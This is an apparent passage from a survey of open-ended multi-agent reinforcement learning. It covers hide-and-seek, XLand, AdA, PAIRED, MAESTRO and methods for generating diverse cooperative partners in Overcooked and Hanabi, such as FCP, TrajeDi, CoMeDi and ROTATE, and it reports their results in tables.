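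Clune agreed that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation". He bet that researchers could identify what made it work and leave out the rest, reducing the computation needed by orders of magnitude, and that growing computing power would make the remainder feasible. He thought this approach was more likely than hand-built AI to reach general intelligence first, but he was highly uncertain and called the amount of computation needed an open question.

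### From game players to automated research

By 2024 the programme's focus had shifted towards language models. Hughes and colleagues argued that models trained on a fixed dataset are not open-ended, because an observer who has learned the data will eventually find nothing new in their output. But such models can suggest sensible variations on an idea and judge which to keep, filling the roles of mutation and selection in evolution. Hughes and colleagues therefore proposed building open-ended systems around them.

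Clune, who worked on MAP-Elites and POET, and Tim Rocktäschel, one of Hughes's co-authors, have since taken this idea into industry. They helped found Recursive Superintelligence, which came out of secrecy on May 13, 2026. According to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026), investors valued the company at $4.65 billion when it had fewer than 30 employees and no product. It planned to launch its first autonomous training system in mid-2026.

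In its launch statement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, Recursive promises AI that improves itself through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". The company wants to automate AI research first and other sciences later. It had published no technical results at launch.

This plan keeps the programme's idea that a system should set its own problems and build on its own solutions, but it does not rely on populations of game players. If it succeeds, it would support Clune's case for automating the invention of AI, but it would not settle whether agents become generally competent by learning among other agents. The Next Web notes that each round of self-improvement might bring smaller gains than the last, much as the simulated worlds of artificial life gradually stopped producing anything new.

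## Did agents trained in ever-changing games become general?

Researchers can directly test whether agents become generally competent by learning among others if they change both the opponents and the tasks during training. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, the agents kept creating new problems for each other within a single game. DeepMind's XLand project also changed the game itself.

### Hide-and-seek

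In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated playground with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. At each step the hiders gain 1 point if no seeker can see any of them and lose 1 otherwise, while the seekers get the opposite. The seekers can't move during a preparation phase at the start of each game. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place but earn nothing for doing so.

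Training was by self-play, and each new strategy on one side created a problem for the other:

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build a shelter out of boxes and lock it in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
| About 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
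| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

The researchers had expected the autocurriculum to end with the locked ramps. Agents could ride boxes only because of a quirk in the simulation that nobody had planned. It lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground, and a box they are holding moves with them.

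The agents also needed a lot of experience to develop this sequence of strategies. In a test of training speed, the standard setup took 132 million games and 34 hours before they learned to lock the ramps. With a quarter as much data in each update, training never converged. Fewer strategies appeared when the researchers varied the playground less, so the changing environment mattered as well as the changing opponents.

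To find out whether the agents had learned anything of wider use, Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks with the same objects and controls. They compared them with untrained networks and with agents that had previously earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. All three kinds of agent received further training on each task:

| Task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
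| Lock four boxes in an unknown order | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked spots | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as an untrained network, but slower to learn |

The last result is the most striking, because hiders had built shelters in many millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse easily. None of the five tasks involves another agent, so they don't test competence with unfamiliar agents. The researchers also acknowledge that the game limits what agents can discover, and they expected no further strategies after the sixth.

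### A space of games

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, tried to remove this limit with XLand, a simulated 3D environment in which every task has three parts:

- **A world:** the terrain, the starting positions of players and objects, and a gadget for each player. One kind of gadget freezes an object for five seconds. The other removes an object or player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting point.
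- **A game:** a goal for each player.
- **Co-players:** the policies that control the one or two other players.

Goals use "and", "or" and "not" to combine simple conditions, such as being near, on or in sight of something. For example, a player might have to either hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one or keep an opponent in view. Each player earns 1 point for every time step in which its goal is met, up to 900 points in a two-minute episode. The agent sees the world from a first-person view and receives its own goal as an input, but not the other players' goals or its current reward.

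If both players have the same goal, the game is fully cooperative. In hide-and-seek, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay out of sight, so exactly one of them scores at any time. Most games fall in between. Suppose one player has to hold a yellow sphere and the other has to be near a yellow pyramid. There are four possible combinations: neither goal is met, both are, only the first is, or only the second is. Stooke and colleagues take the combinations in which at least one player scores and define competitiveness as the share of these in which some player gets nothing. Here that share is 2/3.

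The number of possible tasks is enormous. A 9 × 9 grid allows more than 10^16 terrains, and there are more than 10^37 different two-player games.

### Finding tasks at the right level

Most of these tasks are too easy or too hard for a given agent to learn from. Before accepting a task for training, the system tries it ten times with the agent and ten times with a policy that acts at random. It accepts the task if the agent rarely scores high but reliably beats the random policy, and the random policy does badly. In the paper's example thresholds, the agent must score at most 450 points in all ten attempts and beat the random policy by more than 2 points each time, while the random policy must average less than 5. A task on which the agent scores between 20 and 60 and the random policy scores 1 would pass.

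The best thresholds change as an agent improves, so each agent in the population has its own. Population-based training (PBT) adjusts them along with the learning rate.

Training also went through five generations. Each generation after the first began by learning to imitate the previous generation's best agent, a technique called distillation. That agent also became a co-player for later generations. In the first two generations, agents earned a reward for reaching their goal and then another for undoing it, which encouraged them to explore. Later generations trained on the normal reward.

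Stooke and colleagues tested some of these parts separately. Removing the task filter lowered the score on the agent's weaker tasks by about 65%, and replacing PBT with eight fixed configurations lowered it by about 20%. Every agent in these comparisons trained with a varied pool of co-players, so the results don't show how much that variety contributed.

### Why not use the average?

Some XLand tasks allow much higher scores than others, just as some test partners do in Overcooked. Stooke and colleagues therefore first divide each score by an estimate of the best achievable score, which they get from the best mixture of agents trained so far. But an average of these adjusted scores can still hide complete failures on some tasks.

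Stooke and colleagues compare agents by sorting each one's task scores from worst to best and looking at the percentiles from the 0th to the 50th. One agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well at all of these percentiles and strictly better at one or more. Suppose one agent is perfect on 45% of tasks and scores nothing on the rest, while another gets 30% of the best score on every task. The first has the higher average, 0.45 against 0.30, but the second counts as better because it scores 0.30 at each of these percentiles and the first scores 0. This method favours broad ability over excellence in a few tasks, though it leaves many pairs of agents unranked.

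On test tasks that the agents had never trained on, the results improved between the second and fifth generations:

| | Generation 2 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least 1 point | 91% | 95% |
| Adjusted score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Adjusted score at the 50th percentile | 79% | 112% |

A score can exceed 100% because it is measured against a fixed group of earlier agents, not perfect play. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks across about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds.

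The final agent scored at least 1 point on every test task that a human could solve, so it rarely failed completely. But an agent can score 1 point by meeting its goal for just one of 900 time steps.

### New tasks, but how new were the co-players?

The main test combined 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven co-players, making 11,746 tasks. The agents had met two of the co-players in training, one that stood still and one that acted at random. The other five were new to them, but DeepMind had trained those five earlier in the project on simpler versions of XLand. The headline scores combine the results with all seven.

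The researchers also designed 42 tasks by hand, including hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag, and kept them out of training. In Capture the Flag, the fourth-generation agent could take the opponent's cube but often failed to find its way back. The fifth-generation agent usually brought the cube back. In hide-and-seek, it hid by moving away from the seeker and keeping a ramp between them. Although the full games were new to the agent, it had encountered their parts in training. For example, it had trained on games in which its goal was to see another player who had a different goal.

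In a further test, 13 versions of the final agent, saved at different points in training, played one another in all 169 combinations, though they had never trained against each other. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking and did not forget how to beat earlier ones. In a game modelled on "chicken", where each player can cooperate or try to dominate the other, later versions cooperated more with copies of themselves but tended to dominate the earliest versions. These results are useful evidence about play against unfamiliar opponents, but little evidence about play against people or agents of another design, because all 13 versions came from the same training run.

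The training pool was small too. By the fifth generation it contained the two trivial policies and the best agent from each of the four earlier generations. Those four could pursue many different goals, so their behaviour varied more than you might expect from four agents. Still, XLand varied its tasks far more than its co-players, so its results are mainly evidence for the value of varied tasks.

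The agent never succeeded at "Make Follow", a hand-designed task that bears directly on competence with others. The agent scores when its co-player stands on a particular floor, and since the co-player follows it around, it only has to lead the co-player there. To discover this, it would have had to try different actions and see how the co-player responded. It didn't, even though it experimented readily with objects.

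### Adapting within an episode

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained a successor called AdA to learn from such experiments. The new version of XLand has rules that turn some objects into others. For instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they touch and leave a purple cube. When these rules are hidden, the agent has to discover them by trial and error.

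During training, AdA gets between one and six attempts at a task. The world resets after each attempt, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can get more reward by using early attempts to find out how the task works. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, so any improvement from one attempt to the next is in-context adaptation.

AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 unfamiliar single-player tasks. In one task, combining certain pairs of objects leads to a dead end. AdA tried different combinations in its first attempts, then repeated the right one more quickly after finding it. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its scores improved about as fast as human players' scores, although the humans complained of lag, which may have lowered theirs.

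AdA also did better when it trained on a wider range of tasks, drawn from a pool of 25 billion instead of 200 million, and the larger of two networks benefited more from the bigger pool.

A separate version of AdA trained partly on cooperative two-player tasks, with earlier versions of itself as partners. When two copies played together, they improved with more attempts on almost 90% of the test tasks. In a task that required passing objects over a wall, after a few attempts they divided the work and coordinated their movements. AdA did much worse with the only other test partner, a policy that acted at random. This confirms that a second copy was useful, but not that AdA can adapt to an unfamiliar, competent partner. Two copies of a network may share conventions for coordinating, as self-play partners do.

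### Designing environments by regret

AdA learned better with a curriculum based on estimated regret than with a filter like the one in the original XLand, especially when it had many attempts. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) turned regret into a method for designing environments. They wanted a program to build mazes for an agent to practise in. Random mazes rarely contain long walls or corridors, while a program designed only to make the agent fail can block off the goal.

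Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together. One builds mazes, and the other two, called the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. The builder's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, which serves as an estimate of the protagonist's regret. Suppose that faster solutions earn more and that the builder proposes these four mazes:

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Estimated regret |
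|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long maze | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Maze with no way through | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PAIRED's builder gets the most reward from the short maze, the easiest one the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist has learned it, the builder has to find something harder. A builder rewarded only for the protagonist's failure would get the same reward from any of the last three mazes.

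If training reaches an equilibrium in which the builder and the antagonist together respond as well as possible to the protagonist, the protagonist's policy has the smallest achievable worst-case regret, but training isn't guaranteed to reach one. In tests on unfamiliar mazes, PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and another difficult maze in 18%. Agents trained against a builder rewarded for their failure succeeded in 10% and 0% of attempts, and those trained on random mazes solved neither.

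Later methods mostly dropped the trained builder. In prioritised level replay, a program generates environments at random, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates for training. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that changes to PAIRED, such as rewarding its networks for varied behaviour, made it competitive with these replay methods.

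### Choosing the opponent and the environment together

PAIRED was built for a single agent's tasks. With an opponent present, how difficult an environment is depends on whom the agent meets there. An open field is dangerous against an attacker, while winding corridors may be harder against a player who hides. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, illustrate the problem with an agent's regret against three co-players in four environments:

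| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-player A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Co-player B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Co-player C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |

The agent has the most to learn from co-player A in environment 1, where its regret is 0.6. Environment 3 and co-player C are the hardest on average, but pairing them gives a regret of only 0.4.

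MAESTRO looks for such pairs. It keeps a population of frozen earlier versions of the agent, each with its own list of environments in which the current agent's regret against it is high. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a co-player, usually the one whose list contains the environment with the highest regret. Every other co-player keeps a small chance of selection. With ten co-players, for example, the favourite might have a probability of 91% and each of the others 1%.
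2. Either pick an environment from that co-player's list and train the agent on it, or generate a new one at random.
3. If the environment is new, use the game only to estimate the agent's regret, and add the environment to the list if the estimate is high enough.
4. From time to time, freeze a copy of the agent and add it to the population with an empty list.

Freezing the co-players keeps the estimates meaningful, because an environment that was hard against an opponent might become easy if that opponent kept learning.

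Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO in a version of laser tag and in a two-car racing game. They compared it with six combinations of older methods, each pairing a way of choosing environments (at random or by replay) with a way of choosing opponents (self-play, fictitious self-play or prioritised fictitious self-play). All the agents played one another on 13 laser-tag maps and 21 Formula 1 tracks that none had trained on, and MAESTRO had the best overall results in both games. In a comparison on four maps and three tracks, it also beat specialists that had trained for the same number of updates but only on the test map or track.

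This is a stronger test of generalisation than most because both the environments and the opponents were new, though the opponents came from closely related training methods. MAESTRO's theoretical guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games and applies only if training reaches an equilibrium. Samvelyan and colleagues leave cooperative and mixed-motive games to future work.

Regret can also help find the weaknesses of a finished agent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a search that does this for TiZero, a strong football-playing program. The search divides the pitch into 160 areas and groups starting situations by which area the ball is in. Like MAP-Elites, it keeps one example per group, in this case the situation in which TiZero does worst compared with a reference policy. One of the weaknesses it exposed involves the offside rule.

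### Letting a model watch the game

Regret estimates depend on scores, which don't always reflect progress that a human coach would see. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) therefore uses a vision-language model to recommend what the agents should practise next. The model receives recordings of their games, the win rate and a list of earlier tasks. A separate program matches its answer to the closest valid task.

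The tests used small StarCraft battles in which a team of agents fights together. In one task the team had a win rate of 0%, but a recording showed that it had gained a clear advantage in numbers before losing to the last enemy. A method that relied on scores might have dropped the task, but the model recommended staying with it, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

Overall, the method produced better curricula than both score-based methods and the same model without video. The recommendations took about 1% of the training time. But the model selects from an existing list of battles, so it can't invent new kinds of challenge. The experiment also varied only the battles, not the agents' teammates, so it doesn't show whether such a model could choose useful partners.

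### Beyond the designers' own tasks

The agents generalized somewhat beyond their training tasks, but not far beyond the environment their designers had built. XLand's controls, physics and object types stayed the same throughout. DeepMind claimed only that the agents were "starting to be generally capable within this task space".

Hand-designed tasks showed the agents' limits. XLand's training worlds never left a goal out of reach, but in one test the agent had to get to a higher floor without a ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. This may have been partly luck, and the agent failed when it had to build several ramps. When a chasm separated it from its goal, it fell in and couldn't get out, perhaps because no training world had contained a trap like this. AdA had a similar gap. It could not solve a task that required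 using one object to move another, though human players could. Such situations were very rare in its training tasks.

Broad training did make new tasks easier to learn. Stooke and colleagues gave the XLand agent another 100 million steps, or about 30 minutes, on each of several hand-designed tasks. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the theoretical maximum, while an untrained network reached only 9% with the same amount of practice. This benefit was much larger than that of hide-and-seek training, although the test tasks and measures differed. The agent also learned to lead its co-player to the right floor in an easier version of "Make Follow", but only after this extra training with that co-player.

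## How can training partners be made to differ in ways that matter?

XLand mostly varied the tasks, while research on cooperative games has mostly kept one kitchen or card game fixed and varied the partners. Adding best responses to a population does not guarantee varied partners, since in the door game they all pick the same door. Designers therefore need another source of differences, and many differences are useless because they don't change the help a partner should give. A cook who only fetches onions and one who only serves soup need opposite kinds of help, but taking a different route to the same pot doesn't change the help a cook needs.

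### Different seeds and different skill levels

The simplest way to make training partners differ is to train them from different random seeds. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) use self-play to train 32 Overcooked agents that differ only in their seed. They save three versions of each agent: the untrained network, a version that earns about half of the final reward, and the fully trained agent. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), a new agent then trains with these 96 frozen partners to maximize its average score across them.

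Partners trained from different random seeds are meant to supply different conventions, such as which way to step aside in a corridor, and copies saved partway through training supply different levels of skill. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adjust to them.

Strouse and colleagues tested which kind of variety mattered by leaving out the unfinished versions or by giving the 32 partners four different network designs. The table shows the average number of dishes that a pair delivered per game with three kinds of held-out partner:

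| Training partners | Imitator of human play | Varied self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished agents, four designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three versions (FCP) | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| All three versions, four designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

The result in the last column was expected, because FCP agents had practised with untrained networks. But practising with partners that had not finished training also more than doubled the score with the human imitator. Differences in the partners' skill seem to have helped more than any differences in convention between seeds.

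Training with different random seeds is an inefficient way to find different conventions. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained groups of four self-play agents for a game in which two players must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. Across five groups, the agents settled on an average of 2.8 different landmarks per group, and in one group all four chose the same one. Four random picks would cover 2.7 on average, so changing the seed did about as well as chance. If self-play also picked doors at random in the ten-door game, a designer would need about 29 runs on average to see every door at least once.

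A larger population helps, but the gains shrink as it grows. When paired with the human imitator, FCP agents delivered 8.4 dishes after training with 4 seeds, 10.2 with 16, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games might require an unrealistically large population.

They then recruited 114 people online, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with an FCP agent delivered more dishes than teams with an agent trained by self-play, trained in a population of 32 agents that learned together, or trained with an imitator of human players (p < 0.001 for each). Carroll and colleagues had found that human data gave agents an advantage in this game, but FCP did better without any. The comparison was not entirely fair to the agent trained with the imitator, because the imitator learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen.

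People also preferred the FCP agent to each of the others, though only narrowly to the agent trained with human data (p = 0.047). In kitchens with two pots, the FCP agent used both about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant noticed that some partners moved around them, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

### Rewarding different behaviour

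Instead of hoping that seeds will differ, a designer can reward the partners for differing. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, do this with a method called TrajeDi. It trains n partners, π₁ to πₙ, together with one agent, BR, that should be a good response to all of them. Training maximises

Σᵢ [J(BR, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ)] + J(BR, BR) + α × JSD(π₁, …, πₙ),

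where α sets the weight of diversity. The first three terms ask every pairing to score well, and the last rewards the partners for producing different trajectories, which are complete records of a game's states and actions.

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average amount of information that one game gives an observer about which partner played it, when the partner is picked at random. For two partners, it ranges from 0 bits, if they play identically, to 1 bit, if every game reveals which of them played.

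Trivial differences can score highly on this measure. If two cooks make the same choices for 400 steps, except that one always begins by facing left and the other by facing right, the first step is enough to tell them apart, so the divergence is the full 1 bit. TrajeDi therefore has a setting that controls how far beyond each step the comparison extends. It ranges from comparing whole games to comparing actions step by step and averaging the result, which would give the two cooks only about 1/400 of a bit.

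Lupu, Hu and Foerster demonstrate the method in a game where one player picks a row and the other a column from a table of rewards. Ten combinations earn the full 1 point. Two of these lie in the first column, so a player who picks that column succeeds if the other picks the first or second row. Each of the remaining eight is the only full-scoring combination in its row and column.

Suppose one partner always uses the first row with the first column, and another always uses the second row with the first column. They behave differently, but a single agent can score 1 with both. No single agent can do this with two partners who use the eight isolated combinations, so TrajeDi steers training towards the first column. In 50 runs, agents trained with TrajeDi reached the solution that also works in cross-play. Agents trained with two partners but no reward for diversity did only slightly better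 than chance, much like agents trained alone.

Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern on a smaller scale in Hanabi. Their Other-Play agents averaged 23.65 out of 25 in cross-play, and a best response to a pool of such agents averaged 23.66. Adding the TrajeDi diversity objective raised this to 24.09. Without this objective, training with a population brought no measurable benefit, though the test partners came from other runs of the same method and not from an unfamiliar source.

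*Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) also varies how partial progress is rewarded. It trains a separate TrajeDi population under each of several reward schemes, then chooses every action by a vote among the resulting best responses.

Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training (MEP) rewards different actions instead of different games. It averages the partners' policies and gives a bonus for the entropy of this average, a measure of how unpredictable its next action is. As Teiletche and colleagues show, the bonus has two parts:

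entropy of the average policy = average entropy of each partner + JSD between the partners' actions.

Only the second part of the bonus measures disagreement. If one cook always turns left at a junction and another always turns right, the average policy turns left half the time and has an entropy of 1 bit. If both cooks flip a coin instead, the average policy and the bonus are the same, although the cooks are identical. The game's own reward limits such randomness only where a random choice loses points.

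After building its population, MEP trains the final agent more often with partners it does badly with. In a common setting with four partners, the hardest one appears in 40% of games and the easiest in 10%. MEP reportedly outperformed self-play, TrajeDi and FCP in Overcooked tests with both real people and programs that imitate them.

In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) object to all measures based only on behaviour because such measures ignore the reward. Cooks can take many routes through a kitchen while doing the same job, and a measure of behaviour alone cannot show that the job is the same.

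### Rewarding incompatibility

A cross-play matrix can reveal whether a difference matters, since partners who work well together probably share a convention. Consider four cooks in a ring-shaped kitchen. Ann and Bob both walk clockwise, but Bob pauses at the corners. Cat walks anticlockwise. Dan also walks clockwise, but first turns round on the spot, and if his partner does not do the same, he blocks the way for the rest of the game. Their scores might be:

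| | Ann | Bob | Cat | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 95 | 10 | 0 |
| Bob | 95 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Cat | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The incompatibility of two cooks is their average self-play score (from the diagonal) minus their cross-play score. For Ann and Bob it is 100 − 95 = 5, so Bob's pauses add almost nothing to it. For Ann and Cat it is 100 − 10 = 90, because an agent that works well with both must learn to walk in either direction.

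*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong et al., 2022) presents BRDiv, a method that trains each partner together with its own best response. A partner earns reward for scoring highly with that best response and for scoring poorly with the best responses to other partners. Two partners that needed the same help would score well with each other's best responses, and so would earn less reward. In the paper's experiments, agents trained with these partners cooperated better with skilled, unfamiliar teammates than agents trained with partners from earlier methods.

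Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023) developed LIPO, which trains partners to score well with copies of themselves (self-play) but poorly with each other (cross-play). They prove that incompatible policies can't be similar, which justifies using incompatibility as a sign of real difference. LIPO also encourages small variations in how each partner carries out its strategy. It found more distinct solutions than methods that only reward different behaviour, and agents trained with its partners were more robust in a version of Overcooked with several recipes.

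CoMeDi, a method by Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, builds the population one partner at a time. It trains each new partner to score highly with itself and poorly with the existing partner it scores highest with. If Ann is already in the population, Bob, who scores 95 points with her, would be penalised more than Cat, who scores 10.

### Partners that fail on purpose

The same calculation gives Ann and Dan 100 − 0 = 100, more than Ann and Cat. Dan has only learned to recognise outsiders and ruin the game for them, without finding a useful new way to cook. Researchers call this behaviour self-sabotage and the opening signal a handshake. In Hanabi, partners have sabotaged games by deliberately playing cards they knew could not go on any stack.

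Training with Dan teaches an agent little. An agent that never finds the handshake scores 0 whatever else it does, and one that finds it has learned a trick that works only with Dan.

CoMeDi tries to prevent this with "mixed play". The new partner starts a game with an existing one. At a random moment, a copy of the new partner replaces the existing one, and only points earned after that count. By then Dan would be blocking the way, so he and his copy would score little unless he went back to cooking. Cat would do well, because her copy also walks anticlockwise. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh report that their agent exceeded human-level performance in Overcooked when playing with people.

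Lauffer and colleagues (2025) propose a different remedy, which is to require each generated partner to be a best response to some possible partner. But Wang and colleagues point out in their ROTATE paper that a partner can meet this condition and still commit sabotage in situations that its ideal partner never creates.

### Making new partners for the agent's weaknesses

Most of these methods finish the population before the final agent starts to learn. TrajeDi trains both together, but it rewards partners for doing well with the agent, not for exposing its weaknesses. All of them may therefore miss the partners that the agent would find hardest. ROTATE, which builds on the maze-designing method PAIRED, keeps creating partners in response to the agent. It repeats three steps:

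1. Freeze the agent, and train a new teammate together with a best response to it. The teammate earns reward for the agent's cooperative regret with it.
2. Add the teammate to a collection of all earlier ones.
3. Train the agent with teammates from the whole collection, choosing each equally often.

The loop is a practical attempt to minimise the agent's largest regret with any competent teammate:

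min over agents A, max over competent teammates B, of J(BR(B), B) − J(A, B).

The word "competent" is essential. Wang and colleagues illustrate why with a game in which the agent chooses A or B and the teammate chooses X or Y. Both receive the same reward:

| | Teammate plays X | Teammate plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 5 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | 5 | 0 |

If the agent plays B, its regret is 5 − 5 = 0 with X and 1 − 0 = 1 with Y. A teammate trained only to maximise regret therefore plays Y, which limits the team to 1 point. ROTATE counters this by also rewarding the teammate for its score with its best response, multiplied by a weight λ. X is then worth 5λ and Y is worth 1 + λ, so the teammate switches to X when λ is above 1/4. In any game where the best possible score is 100 and the worst is 0, a weight of 3 guarantees that the teammate can score at least 75 with its best response.

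This guarantee covers only games that the best response plays from the beginning. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot chef in a narrow corridor that stops permanently whenever its partner comes too close. The robot's best response keeps its distance, so the two cook well together, but anyone else is likely to trigger the stop. A teammate could learn this behaviour because it creates regret without lowering the teammate's own score.

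ROTATE therefore measures both regret and competence from every state that comes up in training. It lets the teammate play with the agent for a while, then replaces the agent with the best response. If the robot has already stopped, even the best response can't score from there, and the teammate loses reward. ROTATE also makes the opposite switch, from the best response to the agent. If a handshake was the only obstacle, it has already happened by then, so the agent does well from that point on and the teammate earns little regret.

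In a five-round game where either player can end play for a 1-point penalty, teammates trained for regret from the start of the game ended play almost every time in over a third of the possible situations. ROTATE's teammates almost never ended play. Rewarding competence only from the start of the game reduced this sabotage, but even when that reward had a weight of 5, the average probability of sabotage was still 21%.

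Wang and colleagues compared ROTATE with six other methods in Level-Based Foraging and five Overcooked kitchens, with 9 to 13 held-out teammates for each task. Some came from ordinary self-play, some from BRDiv, and others were hand-written programs. ROTATE had the highest average score on five of the six tasks. The table shows how each method did with its worst teammate, as a share of the best response's estimated score:

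| | ROTATE | CoMeDi | FCP | BRDiv | Partners that minimise the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Cramped Room | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

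The exception is Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has everything it needs to work alone. Practice with hostile partners helps there because it teaches independence. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make a soup alone, the same training gives the worst result. ROTATE clearly leads in most kitchens, but its agent still gets only about a third to a half of the possible score with its most difficult teammate.

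ROTATE was tested with programs that imitate human players, not with real people. It was more consistent than the other methods but not clearly better in every kitchen. Its scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.87, while CoMeDi's ranged from 0.43 to 0.89.

Measuring regret at every state also mattered less in these tasks than in the five-round game. In four of the six tasks, much of its advantage over measuring regret only from the start of the game disappeared once Wang and colleagues added the same reward for competence to the start-of-game version. The collection of old teammates was more clearly useful, since removing it lowered scores in every task except Asymmetric Advantages.

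The best weight for competence was high in three tasks and intermediate in the other three. The agent has little to learn from teammates that are too accommodating, such as the one that plays X.

In Counter Circuit, Wang and colleagues sorted ROTATE's teammates into seven conventions, including passing onions across the counter, receiving them, and working alone along the left side. They saw no blocking or hoarding. They argue that ROTATE is open-ended, as Hughes and colleagues define the term, because it keeps producing teammates that are both new and learnable. But the kitchen and its rules never change, which may limit how many useful conventions ROTATE can find. Each round also trains a teammate and its best response from scratch, which takes a lot of compute.

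### Partners based on human play

Incompatible partners may still behave unlike any person. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans Using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with GAMMA, a method that trains a generative model on recorded games played by people or artificial agents. The model represents each player's style as a short list of numbers, and choosing new numbers produces a new partner. This lets the agent practise with styles that lie between the recorded ones.

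When human recordings are scarce, Liang and colleagues train GAMMA's partner model mostly on artificial agents and use the few human games to favour partners with similar styles. In Overcooked games with real people, GAMMA improved results with both artificial and human data. It addresses the main weakness of training with a single imitator, which represents an average player rather than the range of people an agent might meet. But a model trained on recorded games probably won't produce a strategy that none of the recorded players came close to using.

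### Partners described in words

PopGen, the method of Teiletche and colleagues, uses a language model's general knowledge of how people might play. Given a description of the game, the model proposes many more behaviours than needed, such as playing a cook who only carries onions to the pot, and then selects the best. To measure how much the behaviours differ, the researchers convert each behaviour's description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculate the average distance between these lists.

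Next, the model writes each behaviour as a Python program. The same model, which can also interpret images, then judges from recordings of the program's games whether the program behaves as described. If it fails too often, a different model suggests corrections and the first model tries again. The final agent trains with the finished programs and is paired more often with the ones it does badly with.

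The researchers tested PopGen in four games, with four scripted held-out partners in each. Besides the landmark game, Level-Based Foraging and Overcooked, they used a hunting game in which a player can catch rabbits alone but needs help to catch more valuable stags. PopGen had the highest average reward in all four. The following table gives the average reward with each agent's worst partner, and the standard deviation over five runs:

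| Training partners | Landmarks | Foraging | Hunting | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 31.2 ± 44.6 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 ± 0.52 | 0.49 ± 0.08 | 0.64 ± 0.21 | 11.2 ± 0.5 |
| MEP | 0.62 ± 0.57 | 0.68 ± 0.14 | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 2.3 ± 3.7 |
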